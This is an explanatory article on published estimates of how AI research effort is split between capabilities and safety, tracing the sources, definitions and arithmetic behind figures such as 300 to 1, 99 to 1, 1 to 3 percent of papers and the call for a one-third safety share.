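# Claims about the ratio of AI capabilities work to AI safety work, and the call to spend a third on safety

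## What the ratio claims say and how to read them

The capabilities-to-safety ratio compares the resources spent on making artificial intelligence (AI) more powerful with those spent on keeping it from doing harm. People who warn about AI risk often quote such ratios, usually to argue that safety gets far too small a share. The quoted ratios range between 30 to 1 and 2,000 to 1. They are based on counts of different things, and some of the best-known figures in the debate are not counts.

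Two claims from 2023 show the difference. In March, an essay for readers worried about AI risk estimated that the world had about 300 researchers in machine learning (the technique behind modern AI, in which programs learn from data) for every researcher who specialised in making very capable AI safe. In October, *Managing AI Risks in an Era of Rapid Progress*, by Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and 22 coauthors, asked major technology companies and public funders to spend at least one-third of their AI research and development (R&D) budgets on safety and ethical use. Bengio and Hinton shared the 2018 Turing Award, often called the Nobel Prize of computing, with Yann LeCun for their work on deep learning. Their coauthors on the paper included the computer scientist Stuart Russell and the psychologist Daniel Kahneman.

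The 300 to 1 figure is a descriptive ratio, a claim about how people divide resources now, while the one-third is a prescriptive share, a claim about how they ought to divide them. A better headcount could show that 300 to 1 is wrong, but it couldn't refute the one-third, which depends on the argument for asking for a third rather than a tenth or a half.

Speakers sometimes describe the current ratio and prescribe a different one in the same answer. The University of Toronto's *Risks of artificial intelligence must be considered as the technology evolves* reports an example from Hinton's appearance at the Collision technology conference in June 2023. He described 99 very smart people trying to make AI better for every one trying to stop it from taking over. He then suggested that governments encourage the big companies to put "comparable resources" into understanding how AI might take control,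 which taken literally prescribes a ratio of about 1 to 1. A third kind of claim is a company's promise about its own resources, such as OpenAI's in 2023 to give alignment work 20 percent of the computing power it had secured by then. Outsiders can check such a promise only if the company lets them see how much it used.

### Where capabilities work ends and safety work begins

Capabilities research is work meant to make AI systems do more, or do it better or more cheaply. Examples include training a larger model and inventing an algorithm that reaches the same performance with fewer chips. AI safety research is work meant to prevent harm from AI systems. Alignment research is the part of safety research that tries to make systems pursue the goals their developers intend. Plenty of safety work is not alignment work. For example, a team that tests whether a model could help a criminal break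 into a bank's network is worried about a model that does exactly what its user wants.

The definitions sound clean enough, but people who count draw the outer edge of "safety" in different places. The most detailed boundary among the well-known claims comes from Bengio, Hinton and colleagues (2024), in *Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress*, the version of the October 2023 paper that appeared in the journal *Science* the following May. Their list includes:

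- overseeing systems that can produce false but convincing output
- making systems behave predictably in new situations
- working out what goes on inside a model
- testing for dangerous abilities and for bad intentions
- reducing bias and reflecting the values of the many populations that AI will affect
- building defences against AI-enabled cyberattacks, biological risks and influence operations

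Hinton's figure of one person in a hundred covers only people working on how to stop AI from taking over. A researcher who studies bias in hiring software therefore counts as a safety researcher under the *Science* list but not in Hinton's figure. The ratio changes with the definition of safety research, even if everyone keeps doing the same work.

Bengio and colleagues also offer a test for telling capabilities work from safety work. They say that more computing power and bigger models will advance capabilities but will not by themselves solve the safety problems. This is a useful but slightly imperfect rule of thumb, since they concede that some aspects of robustness (reliable behaviour in unfamiliar situations) do improve as models grow.

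Some work improves both safety and capabilities, so anyone compiling a ratio has to decide how to count it. The standard example is reinforcement learning from human feedback. People rate a model's answers, and developers use the ratings to train a second model that predicts which answers people will like. They then train the original model further, rewarding answers with a high predicted rating. This makes a chatbot less likely to insult its users or explain how to make a weapon. It also turns a program that merely continues text into an assistant that follows instructions, which is a large part of what customers pay for.

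The choice of how to classify ambiguous work can change the ratio more than any counting error. A hypothetical company might have 100 researchers, of whom 70 do only capabilities work, 10 do work that anyone would call safety work, and 20 train models on human feedback. The ratio of capabilities to safety researchers is 9 to 1 if those 20 count as capabilities researchers, but 70 to 30, or a little over 2 to 1, if they count as safety researchers.

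### People, papers, money and computing power

The claims also differ in the resource they measure, and there are four of these in common use.

Ratios of people are the easiest to picture. Besides the 300 to 1 and Hinton's 99 to 1, Tristan Harris cited a "30 to one gap" in "The AI Dilemma", a talk with Aza Raskin transcribed by The Singju Post. Harris is a former design ethicist at Google who co-founded the nonprofit Center for Humane Technology with Raskin. A careful count of people uses full-time equivalents (FTEs), where one FTE is one person's full-time work or the same amount split among several people. A plain headcount counts a student who spends one day a week on safety the same as a full-time specialist.

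Anyone with a database and a list of search terms can count published papers. Bengio and colleagues estimate that 1 to 3 percent of AI publications are on safety. Publication counts miss research that companies do not publish, and companies have commercial reasons to withhold methods that make their models better.

Ratios based on money are the most lopsided. In a podcast interview transcribed by The Singju Post (2026), Harris gave a gap of 2,000 to 1 and credited the estimate to Russell. Globaia's *Interactive Artificial Intelligence Observatory*, an undated web page, puts the ratio between 200 to 1 and 1,200 to 1 and acknowledges that it "depends on how you count".

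Frontier developers (the companies that train the most capable models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind) need computing power, or compute, for nearly every experiment. The public figures for safety's share of compute are mostly demands. Hinton wanted companies to devote 20 to 30 percent of their computing resources to studying how AI might escape human control, according to BNN Bloomberg's *50-50 chance that AI outsmarts humanity, Geoffrey Hinton says* (2024). In April 2025 he told CBS News that the share should be "like a third". CBS then asked the AI companies what share of their compute went to safety research, and none gave a number.

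You can't work out the ratio in one of these resources from the ratio in another. In the imaginary company, the ratio of people is 9 to 1 if the human-feedback team counts as capabilities. Suppose each researcher costs $1 million a year and the company spends another $900 million on research compute (the computing power it uses for research and training rather than for serving customers). If the safety team uses 2 percent of that compute, the compute ratio is 49 to 1. Safety then gets $10 million in salaries and $18 million in compute out of a total of $1 billion, so the ratio of money is about 35 to 1. If the company keeps its best training methods secret and publishes 20 papers that year, half of them on safety, the ratio of papers is 1 to 1.

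So a critic could put this company's ratio at 49 to 1 and its press office could put it at 1 to 1, and both would be correct. Converting one figure to another requires knowing what a researcher costs, how much compute a researcher uses and how often a researcher publishes, separately for capabilities and safety. Harris and Hinton supplied none of that when they quoted their ratios. The example suggests that a ratio in money will usually look worse than a ratio in people at the same organisation, because training a large model takes a great many chips and comparatively few people. Some of the difference between Harris's 30 to 1 for people and his 2,000 to 1 for money may come from the change of unit alone.

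### Turning a ratio into a share

Some speakers give ratios and others give percentages. The safety share is safety resources as a percentage of a stated total. If that total consists only of capabilities work and safety work, a ratio of *r* to 1 means one part safety in *r* + 1 parts:

safety share = 1 / (*r* + 1)

A ratio of 100 to 1 is a safety share of about 1 percent of the total, 300 to 1 is about 0.33 percent, and 2,000 to 1 is about 0.05 percent. A share converts back to a ratio of *r* to 1 with the formula *r* = (1 − share) / share, so a 2 percent share is 49 to 1 and a one-third share is 2 to 1.

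Ratios exaggerate differences when one side is much larger than the other. At 300 to 1, safety's share of the total is about 0.33%, and at 2,000 to 1 it is about 0.05%, a difference of less than a third of a percentage point. The gap between the shares that describe current work and the shares that people recommend is much larger. A funder with a fixed budget split 100 to 1 would have to multiply its safety spending by about 34 to reach one-third.

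The formula fails when the total includes work that is neither capabilities nor safety. AI publications include such work, since a paper that applies an existing model to X-ray images may advance neither. If 2 percent of papers are on safety and half of the rest are neutral, the true ratio is about 25 to 1, not 49 to 1. The same problem affects the one-third demand. Bengio and colleagues describe their third as "comparable to their funding for AI capabilities", but a ratio of 2 to 1 fits that description only loosely. It would fit better if a good part of an R&D budget went to neither purpose.

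The main claims, in order of date, with Globaia's undated range last:

| Date | Speaker | Figure | Resource | Describes or prescribes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| March 2023 | Tristan Harris | 30 to 1 | People | Describes |
| March 2023 | Essay on AI risk | About 300 to 1 | People | Describes |
| June 2023 | Geoffrey Hinton | 99 to 1 | People | Describes |
| October 2023 | Bengio and colleagues | At least one-third | Money | Prescribes |
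| May 2024 | Bengio and colleagues | 1 to 3 percent | Papers | Describes |
| June 2024 | Geoffrey Hinton | 20 to 30 percent | Compute | Prescribes |
| April 2025 | Geoffrey Hinton | About a third | Compute | Prescribes |
| April 2026 | Tristan Harris, crediting Stuart Russell | 2,000 to 1 | Money | Describes |
| Undated | Globaia | 200 to 1 up to 1,200 to 1 | Money | Describes |

### Three questions for any of these figures

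People who quote a ratio often did not calculate it themselves. Harris attributes the 2,000 to 1 ratio to Russell, so any count behind it is Russell's. Harris named no source for the 30 to 1 ratio in his talk, which the Center for Humane Technology's *The AI Dilemma* dates to 9 March 2023 and lists as having 3.6 million views. The page for the podcast version, the Center for Humane Technology's *The AI Dilemma* (2023), gives no ratio and describes safety researchers only as "in short supply". Hinton's 99 to 1 is probably best read as a figure of speech for "hardly anyone". Bengio and colleagues cite two sources that readers can check for their 1 to 3 percent.

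To interpret a ratio, readers need to know who is counted on each side and what region it covers. The 300 to 1 figure is worldwide and counts every machine-learning researcher as working on capabilities, including those whose work has little to do with the most powerful systems. Harris's 30 to 1 figure compares safety researchers with people who build AI or do "gain of function" research on it, a term borrowed from virology, where it means experiments that give a pathogen new abilities. His capabilities group is vaguer than the one in the 300 to 1 figure and could easily be smaller. Hinton's demands about compute are also ambiguous. A third of all a company's computing power is far more than a third of its research compute if most of its chips are used to serve customers, and it is unclear from the news reports which he meant.

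Speakers have used the ratio to support different conclusions. Harris follows his 2,000 to 1 figure by comparing the situation to a car that accelerates 2,000-fold while nobody steers, and concludes that it will crash. He then calls for international limits on dangerous AI. Hinton has drawn a more modest conclusion from the lopsided headcount. In the University of Toronto's *The Godfather in Conversation*, he tells young researchers to look at how many people work on each side and asks them, "Where could you make the most impact?" This is an argument from neglectedness, the idea that extra effort does more good where little effort has gone before.

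Hinton's advice could still be right even if the count were far off, because a newcomer may well do more good in the smaller field whether the ratio is 30 to 1 or 300 to 1. Harris's conclusion about a crash needs a further premise about how much safety work a given amount of capabilities work requires, and we can't establish that by counting how the work is divided now.

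## Counts of people: 30 to 1, 100 to 1 and 300 to 1

The 300 to 1 figure is the only well-known ratio of people that comes with arithmetic readers can check. Leopold Aschenbrenner published it in an essay on 29 March 2023. He later worked on alignment at OpenAI and wrote *Situational Awareness*, a widely read series of essays on how soon superhuman AI might arrive. He wrote that there were "plausibly" 100,000 capabilities researchers in the world and 300 alignment researchers, which gives a ratio of 333 to 1. He rounded this to about 300 to 1.

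Aschenbrenner thought outsiders could easily conclude, as he once had, that a large and well-funded movement had the problem under control. He used the ratio to correct that impression, as part of a pitch to recruit researchers. He argued that alignment was solvable and that the world's best machine learning researchers should be working on it in billion-dollar projects.

### The 100,000 capabilities researchers

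As his only evidence for the 100,000, Aschenbrenner wrote that 30,000 people attended the International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML), one of the field's main annual meetings, in 2021. He did not show how he got from 30,000 to 100,000. Presumably he reasoned that the whole field must be several times larger than the attendance at one conference.

But 2021 was an unusual year to choose, because ICML took place online. Our World in Data's *Annual attendance at major artificial intelligence conferences* (2025) charts figures from the AI Index, Stanford University's yearly survey of the field. It notes a "significant spike" in ICML attendance in 2021 and attributes it to the virtual format. The spike is consistent with a figure as high as 30,000 but doesn't confirm it. Someone who registered from home to watch two talks would count as much as someone who presented a paper.

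Conference organisers also had no common way of counting people online. *The AI Index 2021 Annual Report* (2021) shows total attendance at nine conferences almost doubling in 2020. According to its footnotes, one conference counted users on the platform that hosted its talks, while another counted registrations. A third estimated its attendance at 450 because some participants may have joined Zoom anonymously. A robotics conference had a very high number because people could watch its events for up to three months. Our World in Data's 2026 edition of the chart still adds in-person, online and hybrid attendance together, and warns that this makes comparisons between years harder.

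It is also unclear how many of the attendees were capabilities researchers. A big machine learning conference draws students, recruiters, statisticians and people from companies that want to use the technology, as well as some of the alignment researchers whom Aschenbrenner's ratio counts separately. *Convening during COVID-19* (2020) describes a Women in Machine Learning event at ICML 2020, which was held online. The organisers' surveys found that many participants had never been to a machine learning conference before. The organisers thought the virtual setting, a lower ICML price and their own funding for registration fees had all helped attendance. This suggests that cheap online access brought in newcomers, but a single event run by a group that exists to bring more women into the field can't show the make-up of the whole conference.

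Attendance figures also leave out the many engineers who train large models but never go to ICML, so 100,000 could be about right for the number of machine learning researchers worldwide. Aschenbrenner at one point writes "researchers working on ML/AI in total", which sensibly describes what he was estimating. The weak step is calling all of these people capabilities researchers, since they include people who use machine learning for things like forecasting crop yields. Later in the essay, Aschenbrenner describes the same community as a pool of talent for alignment, so he can't have thought of them all as working against alignment.

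The number was in circulation before he used it. Benjamin Todd, a co-founder of the careers charity 80,000 Hours, wrote in a 2022 Twitter thread that more than 100,000 researchers worked on AI capabilities. He compared them with about ten AI safety groups of about ten researchers each, a ratio of 1,000 to 1. Todd was arguing that AI safety could still use more people.

We know of the thread from *Estimating the Current and Future Number of AI Safety Researchers* (McAleese, 2022), an online post that tried to replace such guesses with a count. McAleese cited Todd's 100,000 but disagreed with it in a footnote. He wrote that his own estimate would be "far lower" because he would only count people as capabilities researchers if they push the state of the art forward. He didn't give a number, but he was almost certain that capabilities researchers outnumbered safety researchers. Aschenbrenner's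 300 comes from the same post, so the 300 to 1 ratio combines McAleese's count of safety researchers with the 100,000 he had already rejected.

### The 300 safety researchers

Good evidence suggests that Aschenbrenner used McAleese's count. He credited the number to "a recent post" that estimated 300 full-time technical AI safety researchers, and McAleese's summary gives that estimate in nearly the same words. The web page for McAleese's post also lists Aschenbrenner's essay among the later posts that link to it. Aschenbrenner added that 300 sounded plausible to him "if we're counting generously".

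A commenter on McAleese's post pointed out that 80,000 Hours and an introduction to effective altruism (a movement that tries to find the most effective ways of doing good) had both already given a figure of about 300, apparently from a database called AI Watch. The 80,000 Hours figure, which had a 90 percent confidence interval of 100 to 1,500, covered everyone working to reduce existential risk from AI, meaning the risk of human extinction or a comparable catastrophe. McAleese's 300 covered only technical researchers, and he put the total at 400.

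He listed the organisations, estimated the number of full-time-equivalent safety researchers at each, and added up the estimates. He defined AI safety as work to reduce existential risk from advanced AI, which excludes research on bias or on the safety of self-driving cars. Where possible, he used a web page that named an organisation's researchers. Otherwise, he asked someone who worked there, counted the people named on its safety publications, or fell back on LinkedIn.

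The technical list had 21 named organisations and research groups. The Centre for Human-Compatible AI at Berkeley had 25 researchers, DeepMind and OpenAI had 20 each, and Anthropic had 15, though McAleese had low confidence in Anthropic's number. The largest entry, "Other", had 80 people. For this entry, he counted the people who had posted on the Alignment Forum, a website for technical discussion, over about six months and didn't belong to an organisation on the list. Many were independent researchers or students. The list totalled 277, which he rounded to 300. A second list, of people working on subjects such as AI policy and governance, totalled 86, which he rounded to 100.

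McAleese also gave each row a low and a high figure, and the technical rows add up to a range of 99 to 558. This range exaggerates one kind of uncertainty, because it assumes that his estimates were all too high or all too low, but it doesn't account for organisations missing from his list. If the 100,000 stays fixed, 300 to 1 becomes a range from about 180 to 1 to about 1,000 to 1. McAleese concluded that the right order of magnitude was probably around 100 full-time researchers, which would give Todd's 1,000 to 1 again.

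Readers found mistakes, and he corrected many of them. An early version counted some Alignment Forum authors twice, once as forum authors and once as employees. He removed two organisations from the non-technical list because they seemed to have no full-time researchers. One commenter reworked the non-technical total and got about 55, roughly 40 percent below the 93 on the list at that point. Even people who knew these small organisations well could disagree that much about how many researchers they had.

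A list of organisations will miss people who do safety work at places not known for it. A university lab may study how to make image classifiers reliable in bad weather without anyone there calling it AI safety. An engineer at a company may spend half the week making a chatbot more honest and have the job title "machine learning engineer". Different methods can also give very different totals. In January 2023 another estimator compared McAleese's count with two others. After small changes to the categories, McAleese's list gave a mean of 267 FTEs in technical safety, while one of the alternatives gave 580, with a 90 percent interval from 125 to 1,848.

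Aschenbrenner's figures for OpenAI show the same problem inside one company. He compared its staff of about 400 with the about 7 researchers on its scalable alignment team, which worked on how to align systems too capable for people to supervise. That is 56 other employees for each member of the team, though he noted that not all of the 400 were researchers. Six months earlier, McAleese had put the number of technical safety researchers at OpenAI at 20, which makes the ratio 19 to 1.

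### The 2025 update

McAleese repeated the exercise in 2025 and estimated about 600 FTEs in technical safety and 500 in non-technical work, or 1,100 in total. The technical list had 70 entries. He used an AI research tool, Gemini Deep Research, to find organisations and visited their websites to estimate the size of each. He fitted a curve to the technical numbers and got growth of 21 percent a year. His 2022 model had predicted 484 technical FTEs for 2025, but the new list had 620 after he removed organisations that had closed.

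Some of that increase is real. The UK's AI Security Institute (50 technical FTEs on the new list) and METR (31), which tests models for dangerous abilities, did not exist in 2022. But some of it comes from adding organisations that already existed then. McAleese's table dates the Stanford Center for AI Safety (20 FTEs) to 2018 and Sharon Li's research group at the University of Wisconsin–Madison (10) to 2020, but neither was on the 2022 list. The new list also has at least one apparent error, because Apart Research appears twice, with 10 FTEs in one row and 40 in the other, and the total of 70 organisations includes both.

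The non-technical count grew fivefold, and the criteria for inclusion in it clearly changed. The European AI Office, founded in 2024, accounts for 50 of the 489 FTEs. The Ada Lovelace Institute and the AI Now Institute account for 15 each, though McAleese left both out in 2022, when they were already several years old. In 2022 he described the category as research on governance and policy, plus work about the field itself, but the newer count also includes 20 FTEs for Pause AI, a group that lobbies for a halt to AI development.

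Readers objected to both overcounting and undercounting. A researcher at Cambridge's Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence, which the list credits with 25 FTEs, thought that perhaps a quarter of the centre's work concerned the risks of very advanced AI. An academic who works on technical safety argued that the undercount was the bigger error, since many people do such research at places that don't call themselves AI safety organisations. He suggested describing the result as the number of people working at AI safety organisations, and McAleese agreed that this was what he had measured.

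The estimates for frontier developers are probably the least reliable. The 2025 technical list has 40 people at Anthropic, 30 at Google DeepMind and 15 at OpenAI. Outsiders have no good way to check these figures, because job titles and public team pages don't show how people divide their time. A headcount also leaves out the AI agents that now do some of the research inside these companies.

### How much the ratio moves

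Putting different totals into Aschenbrenner's division shows how much depends on them.

| Capabilities side | Safety side | Ratio |
|---|---|---|
| 100,000 (his estimate of the field) | 300 (technical, 2022) | 333 to 1 |
| 30,000 (his figure for ICML 2021) | 300 (technical, 2022) | 100 to 1 |
| 100,000 | 1,100 (technical and non-technical, 2025) | 91 to 1 |
| 30,000 | 1,100 (technical and non-technical, 2025) | 27 to 1 |

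The last two rows are only illustrations. They compare a safety count from 2025 with totals that Aschenbrenner used in 2023, and the capabilities side has surely grown since then. They also add policy researchers and campaigners to the safety side without adding comparable people, such as product managers or lobbyists, to the capabilities side. Part of the change comes from counting non-technical staff rather than from growth. McAleese's total for 2022 was 400 with those staff included, which alone takes the ratio from 333 to 1 down to 250 to 1.

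Still, the highest ratio in the table is about 12 times the lowest, even though every input comes from someone who takes the risk seriously and was trying to get the number roughly right. The 100 to 1 in the second row depends on treating a single online conference as the world's entire capabilities workforce, so it doesn't independently support Hinton's 99 to 1.

Aschenbrenner also applied a stricter test to safety than to capabilities. He counted people toward safety only if they worked full-time on reducing existential risk, but counted everyone in machine learning toward capabilities. The ratio would be lower with a stricter test for capabilities, like McAleese's requirement that people push the state of the art forward, or a looser test for safety that included people who study bias or robustness.

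The 300 to 1 ratio is best read as comparing the whole field of machine learning with a small community devoted to one kind of risk. Read that way, it is probably right to within a factor of about three. It is much less useful for estimating how many people are making frontier systems stronger for each person trying to make them safe, which is the question most listeners would have in mind. Nobody quoted here has counted the people making frontier systems stronger.

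### Harris's 30 to 1 and Hinton's 99 to 1

Harris's figure is slightly older than Aschenbrenner's, because he and Raskin gave "The AI Dilemma" almost three weeks before Aschenbrenner's essay came out. In The Singju Post's transcript, Harris describes how quickly companies are putting chatbots into products, including one that teenagers use. He then says that at least there are lots of safety researchers, and gives the ratio to show that there aren't.

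Harris named no source for the ratio. The speakers mention dozens of phone calls with people in AI safety, and the figure may well have come from one of them. Harris also told the audience that there was "no research" on how to align AI systems in the longer term. That was wrong, because the previous September McAleese had listed nearly 300 people doing technical safety research. The error suggests that the speakers were not very careful about the size of the field.

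The 30 to 1 ratio isn't absurd. If there were 300 safety researchers, it would imply 9,000 people building advanced AI or experimenting with its abilities, and a strict definition of capabilities research might give a similar number. Hinton's 99 to 1 would imply 29,700. But these figures are calculated from the ratios themselves, so they can't replace an actual count, which neither man offered.

Harris and Raskin used the figure to alarm people with influence. They had shown their slides to heads of institutions and major media organisations in New York, Washington and San Francisco, according to the Center for Humane Technology. They mainly asked companies to slow the release of large language models to the public. Harris said he was not asking anyone to stop the research, and he didn't call for any specific increase in safety researchers.

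Hinton made his Collision remark in an interview with Nicholas Thompson, the chief executive of *The Atlantic*, and cited no count. According to Marie Boran's *Godfather of AI*, an article for the company that runs the conference, he followed the 99 to 1 figure with "maybe you want it more balanced." He wanted companies to run experiments on how an AI system might try to gain control, before any system was smarter than people. He had worked at Google until that spring, so his informed impression deserves some weight, though it is not a measurement.

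### Who counts as working on alignment

The count of safety workers can be much smaller if only some safety work qualifies. On 12 June 2026, Nguyen and Barnett (2026), who both work in AI safety, wrote in *PSA*, a short post on the forum LessWrong, that almost nobody was working on alignment. They soon decided that the title was needlessly provocative and changed it to say that almost nobody is *directly* working on *superintelligent* alignment, meaning the alignment of systems far more capable than people.

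Their short list of those who do includes the Alignment Research Center, a small nonprofit pursuing a theoretical research programme set out by its founder, Paul Christiano, and "probably" Sequent, a new group that had announced itself the day before. It also includes parts of Google DeepMind and some scattered people at universities or working alone, and it ends with two question marks. Nguyen and Barnett classify most of the remaining AI safety community as doing indirect work, such as testing what models can do, assessing risks, shaping policy, and developing ways to contain a model that may be misaligned.

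One of the first replies on the same page called this a significant overstatement. The commenter estimated that "probably a few hundred people" do research that can fairly be called direct alignment work, and agreed that this is fewer than most people would think. The estimate includes people who look for ways to supervise models on tasks that humans struggle to check, study why a model trained to be honest in one setting stays honest in another, or try to work out what happens inside a model. Neither the reply nor the post it answers includes a headcount.

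The two sides mostly agree about what work people are doing, but they disagree about whether making today's models behave well helps with aligning superhuman ones. According to the reply, many of the lessons will carry over. On this view, researchers can align systems slightly more capable than people and then use them to help align the next generation, and saying that such work isn't alignment would stretch the definition.

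Another commenter gave the opposite argument, though they only partly agreed with it. On this view, superhuman systems may differ so much from current ones that success now is weak evidence of success later, and people who aim to fix current models will tend to choose methods that work only because those models are weak. That would be a reason to reserve the word "alignment" for the harder problem.

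The authors' line is somewhat inconsistent, and they say they don't hold strong views on exactly where to draw it. They include some of DeepMind's work on debate, a method in which AI systems argue against each other so that a human judge can spot the flaws. One commenter asked why debate should count when other work on current models doesn't, since debate won't keep working as systems become arbitrarily capable. The commenter also pointed out that "alignment" could mean methods that work at any level of capability, or only methods good enough for the first superhuman systems. The second goal may be much easier, and it may be enough if those systems have time to help align their successors.

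In 2025, McAleese listed 4 FTEs at the Alignment Research Center and 100 in total at three organisations that test models (METR, Apollo Research and the AI Security Institute). Most of the people at those three do indirect work by Nguyen and Barnett's standard. Nguyen and Barnett gave no total of their own, but if, for example, their groups came to 40 people, the ratio with Aschenbrenner's 100,000 would be 2,500 to 1. With 300 people, a fair reading of "a few hundred", it would be the familiar 333 to 1.

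Aschenbrenner had made a similar complaint in 2023. He accepted 300 as the size of the field, but said that barely anyone in it was tackling the core difficulty of aligning systems that people can't supervise. He thought much of the theoretical work was too far removed from real models, and much of the practical work was likely to fail once models became superhuman. He concluded that the field needed many more good researchers. Nguyen and Barnett did not draw that conclusion. They had written their post after meeting someone who assumed that a large part of the safety community worked on aligning superhuman AI, and they said they were neutral about whether the real division of labour was good or bad.

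## Counts of papers: the 1 to 3 percent figure

Papers are easier to count than people, because databases list them and nobody has to estimate how researchers divide their time. The best-known count is in the May 2024 *Science* article, where Bengio and colleagues estimate that 1 to 3 percent of AI publications are on safety. In the October 2023 version, they had said only that humanity was putting "far less" into safety than into making AI more powerful. They added the percentage directly after that claim, so readers will naturally take the share of papers as evidence about the share of effort.

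The authors don't explain how they arrived at the range, but they cite two sources. One is a 2022 report from the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a policy research centre at Georgetown University. The other is the AI safety page of the Research Almanac, an online dashboard of research statistics, which they consulted on 12 February 2024. The Emerging Technology Observatory (ETO), a CSET project, produces the almanac, so both sources come from CSET.

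### The 2022 report: eight clusters of papers

Helen Toner, then CSET's director of strategy, wrote the report with Ashwin Acharya, a former research analyst there. Acharya is also a coauthor of the *Science* article, so the article's citation of the report is not an outside endorsement of the count. The overlap is not improper, and it probably meant that someone on the article's team knew the number's weaknesses.

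*Exploring Clusters of Research in Three Areas of AI Safety* (Toner and Acharya, 2022) defines AI safety as technical research on avoiding unintended behaviour in AI systems, which excludes legal, political and social research. It covers three areas. Robustness research deals with failures such as a car's software mistaking a stop sign for a speed limit sign because of a few stickers. Interpretability research tries to explain what happens inside a model. Reward learning research tries to have a system infer what people want instead of following a goal written by a programmer.

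They didn't search for individual papers. They started from CSET's Map of Science, which groups the world's research papers into clusters according to which papers cite one another, and narrowed it down in four steps:

1. They took keywords from three overviews of the field, such as "adversarial example", "inverse reinforcement learning" and any word beginning with "interpretab". They left out "distributional shift" because researchers use the term all over machine learning.
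2. They listed the clusters in which at least 5 percent of papers contained a keyword and at least half were AI papers. There were 42.
3. They read 20 to 30 titles from each cluster and dropped those that were mainly about something else, such as spelling correction or electronic health records. This left 13.
4. They read a random sample of titles and abstracts from each of the 13, and dropped any cluster in which less than 40 percent of the papers looked relevant to safety. Eight remained.

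The eight clusters held 15,197 papers. Toner and Acharya calculated the total by counting the papers in every cluster that was more than half about AI, nearly 2,000 clusters with over 1.9 million papers. The eight clusters therefore made up 0.8 percent of the total, and Toner and Acharya concluded that safety may make up less than 1 percent of AI research.

The 15,197 includes every paper in the eight clusters, relevant or not. Multiplying each cluster's size by the share of its papers that Toner and Acharya judged relevant gives roughly 12,400 to 12,700, or about 0.7 percent. This is a range because one of their tables lists 81 percent of a cluster on learning from human feedback as relevant, while another lists 56 percent. The opposite error, leaving out relevant papers, could well be larger. They thought it likely that many were in clusters that failed their tests, such as reward-learning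 papers in clusters about reinforcement learning in general.

The subjects of the papers matter more than either error. The largest cluster, with 29 percent of the papers, is almost entirely about adversarial examples, which are inputs designed to make a model fail. Another cluster, with 15 percent, is about robots that learn from people, mostly by copying demonstrations. Toner and Acharya called their decision to include learning from demonstrations "borderline". They excluded a ninth cluster of 1,268 papers from the count because it wasn't mainly technical. That cluster contains Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* and "Concrete Problems in AI Safety", a 2016 paper that turned worries about AI risk into research problems. So most of the 15,197 papers probably have little to do with losing control of very capable AI, which is one of the main dangers in the *Science* article.

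The 0.8 percent figure also counts old papers along with new ones. The robustness clusters contained almost nothing from before 2014 and began growing quickly around 2017, so a count of only recent papers would probably have given a higher share. Toner and Acharya asked readers to treat the work as an exploratory first look.

### The almanac: a trained classifier

The almanac's definition of safety is wider. ETO counts research on making AI systems do their intended jobs in the real world with few harmful side effects. This includes work on robustness, explainability, alignment, bias, testing deployed systems, training users, and systems that work well alongside people. It usually excludes research agendas and most work on privacy, and papers on public policy are unlikely to qualify. ETO calls the definition "broad by design" and warns that people with a narrower idea of safety may have a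 different body of research in mind.

This is fairly close to the list of safety problems in the *Science* article, which also includes bias. But Bengio and colleagues want research on tools to stop AI-enabled cyberattacks, while ETO normally excludes AI systems that detect network intrusions, because it regards intrusion as a problem that exists independently of AI.

ETO trained a classifier to apply the definition because there were too many AI articles to read by hand. CSET staff first marked a set of articles as safety or not safety. ETO then collected simple rules for guessing the label from clues such as keywords and year of publication, and kept the rules that were correct for at least 74 percent of the articles they picked out. It used these rules to roughly label a training set, trained the classifier on those labels, and tested it on a separate set of articles. It then ran the classifier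 on all the English-language AI articles in its database.

In April 2024, two months after Bengio and colleagues consulted the almanac, ETO's *The state of global AI safety research* reported about 30,000 safety articles from 2017 to 2022. That was 2 percent of all AI research, which implies a total of about 1.5 million articles.

Because safety articles are so rare, even a low error rate in the classifier can distort the count substantially. If it wrongly flagged 1 percent of the articles that were not about safety, it would produce nearly 15,000 false positives, half of the reported total. That error rate is hypothetical, and any safety articles the classifier missed would lower the count. ETO acknowledges some false positives and tells readers to treat its numbers as estimates.

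The 2 percent is also an average over six years in which the share rose. Safety research more than quadrupled between 2017 and 2022, growing by 315 percent. AI research as a whole "more than doubled" in the same period, according to ETO's *The state of global AI research*. The safety share could therefore have been up to twice as high in 2022 as in 2017.

Neither source gives a figure of 3 percent. Toner and Acharya's 0.8 percent rounds up to 1, and ETO's 2 percent is the middle of the range, so the 3 is presumably an allowance for error, which seems reasonable given how imprecise both counts are. The same institution produced both counts, but with different methods and definitions, so their rough agreement is some evidence that the share is in the low single digits.

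The almanac defines safety research much more broadly than the headcounts do. Its 30,000 articles average 5,000 a year. If the 300 technical safety researchers in McAleese's 2022 count had written all of them, each would have had to publish about 17 a year. The almanac must cover a far larger group of people, most of whom would not have appeared on his list. This is a large part of why the ratio of papers can be near 50 to 1 while the ratio of people is near 300 to 1.

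### Fifty capabilities papers for every safety paper

In a June 2023 paper on how AI could cause a catastrophe, Dan Hendrycks, Mantas Mazeika and Thomas Woodside wrote that there were fifty papers on general AI capabilities for every AI safety paper, which is a safety share of about 2 percent. Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit. The three wanted AI companies to put a much larger part of their staff and budgets into safety.

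Hendrycks and his coauthors cite the same almanac for the 1 to 3 percent figure, so this is not independent support for it. According to ETO's *Documentation*, the almanac first appeared on 19 May 2023 and had a major data update that November. Hendrycks's team cited it within weeks of its release and Bengio's team consulted it after the update, so the two figures come from different versions of its data.

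The almanac's 2 percent is also a share of English-language AI articles of every kind, including those in obscure journals, not just of papers at the top machine learning conferences. A later project used a language model to classify every paper accepted at the three leading conferences (ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS) from 2019 on, based on its title and abstract. It used a narrower definition of safety, with separate categories for fairness and general reliability, and put the share at 1.0 percent in 2022 and 1.5 percent in 2023.

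Hendrycks and his coauthors also count every paper that isn't about safety as a capabilities paper, including those that only apply existing methods to other fields. ETO's *Announcing Updates to the Research Almanac* (2026) estimates that roughly 10 percent of English-language AI research has a medical application. If none of those papers advanced capabilities, removing them would lower the ratio from 49 to 1 to 44 to 1. Removing applications in other fields, such as farming and finance, would lower it further.

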